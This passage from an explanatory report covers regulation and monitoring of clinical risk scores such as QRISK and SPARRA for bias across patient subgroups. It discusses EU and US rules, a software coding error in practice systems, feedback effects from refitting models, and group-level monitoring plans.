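The EU AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring subgroup tests. Its duties for high-risk systems cover AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, and EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions. Developers must examine their data for possible biases and state in their technical documentation how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. This requires subgroup testing, but the Act does not specify a metric or an acceptable gap between groups. It is debatable whether a fixed regression such as QRISK3 counts as AI under the Act.

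These duties do not yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The Act, as passed in 2024, applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028.

#### US rules on decision tools

In the United States, a 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scores as well as AI. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule does not explicitly require subgroup testing.

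Focusing on inputs can miss some biased tools. The cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for tools with race as an input would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule's future is also uncertain, as Runquist described US federal requirements in this area as being narrowed in November 2026.

#### The call for mandatory requirements

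The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* in September 2026, after a roundtable in July. In its announcement, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), the Observatory says that AI used in the NHS must embed racial equity and that the health service should involve diverse communities early. Bone's article in *The Pharmaceutical Journal*, *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (2026), reported the Observatory's call for mandatory requirements.

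The Department of Health took part in the roundtable, but the government does not appear to have replied directly to the report. Its October response was to the National Commission.

Making subgroup tests mandatory would close the gap in the device rules, but records often lack ethnicity, so the recording of ethnicity would have to be mandatory too. Otherwise many manufacturers could truthfully report that they had too little data to run the tests.

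### Wrong codes in practice software

A model that passes every validation check can still give patients the wrong score if the software running it has errors. In May 2016, the MHRA announced that it was investigating the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, TPP's practice software, which about a third of English practices used. The formula was sound, but there were errors in the software's code mapping, which matches codes in the record to risk factors. As a result, some patients' scores were too high and others too low.

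The press reported that the fault might date back to 2009 and affect up to 300,000 patients, while the MHRA said that it affected a limited number of patients and that the clinical risk was low. TPP corrected the software, and GPs had to contact patients whose treatment might need to change. No breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the error affected some groups more than others.

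A mapping error can easily affect some groups more than others. Suppose the software stops recognising the code for former smokers, who have 1.2 times the risk of otherwise identical people who never smoked. A former smoker with a true risk of 11% now scores 9.2% and is no longer offered a statin. If 40% of men over 65 and 10% of women under 45 are former smokers, the error affects the older men at four times the rate of the younger women.

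Validation studies don't detect such errors, because researchers usually calculate the score with their own code on a research database. The direct test is to enter a fixed set of invented patients into the practice software after every update and compare the results with the developer's scores. The set should include every code for each risk factor, since a test with only the most common smoking code would miss an error in the others.

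Drift in coding, as in the earlier example of glaucoma drugs, is slower and harder to notice. English practices also began moving from the older Read codes to a new system, SNOMED CT, in 2018, so developers had to translate their code lists. SPARRA version 4 was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, according to the Vallejos Group, and both coding and patients may have changed in the eight years since. Version 4's calibration in each group should be checked on recent data before it replaces version 3.

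### When successful treatment hides the risk

A score can also become inaccurate because GPs use it successfully to prevent admissions. The high-risk patients they helped then look low-risk in the records, and a model refitted to those records will give similar patients lower scores. Researchers call this feedback "performative prediction", and they call refitting without allowing for it "naive updating".

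In this invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people with a 30% risk of emergency admission. A GP review halves the risk, but the model flags people for review only if they score 20% or more. GPs reach 80% of those flagged in group A but 20% in group B, where appointments are harder to get. The developer refits the model after each round.

| Model | Predicted, A | Admitted, A | Predicted, B | Admitted, B |
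|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30% | 18% | 30% | 27% |
| Second version | 18% | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| Third version | 30% | 18% | 27% | 27% |

The first version predicts everyone's untreated risk correctly. In group A, the reviews reduce admissions to 18% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30%), and the second version is trained on this lower figure. Group A's predicted risk falls below the cut-off, so its reviews stop and 120 more people are admitted than in the first round. The third version is trained on these higher admissions and flags the group again. Group B stays above the cut-off because so few of its members receive a review.

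As in the earlier statin example, an ordinary calibration audit would make the mistake more likely, because after the first round the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is 0.6 in group A and 0.9 in group B.

It is not known how strong this effect is for SPARRA, and it could run the other way. Introducing PRISM, a similar score, slightly increased emergency admissions in the Welsh trial, and feedback of that kind would make high-risk patients look even riskier.

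One remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients who receive no score, so that their outcomes show the risk without the intervention. The Vallejos Group has examined the ethics of this, including consent and whether it is acceptable to withhold a score that may help. It is also difficult to be fair between groups, because estimating a 30% risk to within 4.5 percentage points takes about 400 people, whatever the group's size. That is 0.4% of a group of 100,000 but 4% of a group of 10,000, so members of the smaller group are ten times as likely to go without a score. In group A, holding out 400 people would mean about 48 extra admissions.

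If practices record who received a review and why, the weighting described earlier for statins is a less burdensome way to estimate what would have happened without the review. Updating less often also reduces the problem but leaves the model exposed to drift. The Vallejos Group's AMUSE method simulates possible episodes of drift to learn when an update is worth making.

### Monitoring by group

Some faults show up within days, while others take years. A monitoring plan can match the frequency of each check to how quickly the data arrive:

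| How often | What to log for each group | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| After each software update | Scores of the invented test patients, and the model version | Any difference from the correct score |
| Monthly | Number of people scored, missing inputs, share at or above the threshold | A change of more than three standard errors |
| Quarterly | Share of flagged patients who receive an offer, and share who accept | A gap between groups above a limit set in advance |
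| Yearly | Observed and expected events, and error rates at the threshold | An O/E interval wholly outside 0.9 to 1.1 |

The limit of three standard errors keeps false alarms rare. Suppose a service scores 5,000 new patients a month in one group, and 40% normally reach the threshold. One standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a share below 37.9% or above 42.1% triggers a check. With ten groups, the service makes 120 such comparisons a year. It can expect about one false alarm every three years, compared with six a year at the usual 5% significance level. SPARRA scores mostly the same people every month, so its limits should instead be based on how much its figures have varied in the past.

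The yearly check can take years to detect a problem in a small group. If a model predicts 320 events in a group and 400 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted events is 1.25, with an interval of 1.13 to 1.38, which meets the trigger. With 40 events against 32 predicted, the ratio is the same but the interval is 0.92 to 1.70. At that rate, the service would need to combine about six years of data to reach the trigger. For a ten-year score such as QRISK3, the yearly check also needs a prediction for a shorter period, because ten years is too long to wait to find out that a score is wrong.

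A trigger should start an investigation rather than an automatic correction. The investigation should look for a software error first, because that is quick to confirm and affects patients every day. It should then check for changes in coding and in treatment. Recalibration should come last because, as in the feedback example, a correction can remove care from patients who need it. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the score or return to the previous version while the investigation continues.

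SPARRA has a public dashboard that shows how versions 3 and 4 perform by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and place. Few risk scores are this open, and a GP on an island can see how the score performs for islanders. But the dashboard presents a retrospective analysis, so it would not reveal a fault that began last month. Public Health Scotland already calculates scores monthly, so it could add current figures for missing inputs and score distributions in each group without waiting a year to see who is admitted.

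Monitoring can find things beyond the score itself, as a hospital example shows. CHARTwatch is an early-warning model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care among patients on general medical wards. In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared patients from late 2020 to mid-2022, after the model was introduced, with patients from an earlier period. They calculated which earlier patients the model would have flagged so that they could compare similar groups.

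Sensitivity was broadly similar by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, but the oldest patients had more false alarms. The care that followed an alert changed more in some groups than in others. Among homeless patients, the share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Staff may have begun having conversations they had previously missed. They may also have been quicker to discuss limits on treatment with homeless patients, which would be a concern. The number of orders alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

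Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, and no subgroup showed a significant change after correction for multiple comparisons. The study had too few events to examine combinations of characteristics, and without random assignment, other changes at the hospital could explain the fall. The researchers had no data on how clinicians responded to alerts, so they could not tell whether differences in care came from the model or the staff. To avoid the same problem, general-practice software would have to record whether a clinician opened the score, what the clinician offered and whether the patient accepted.
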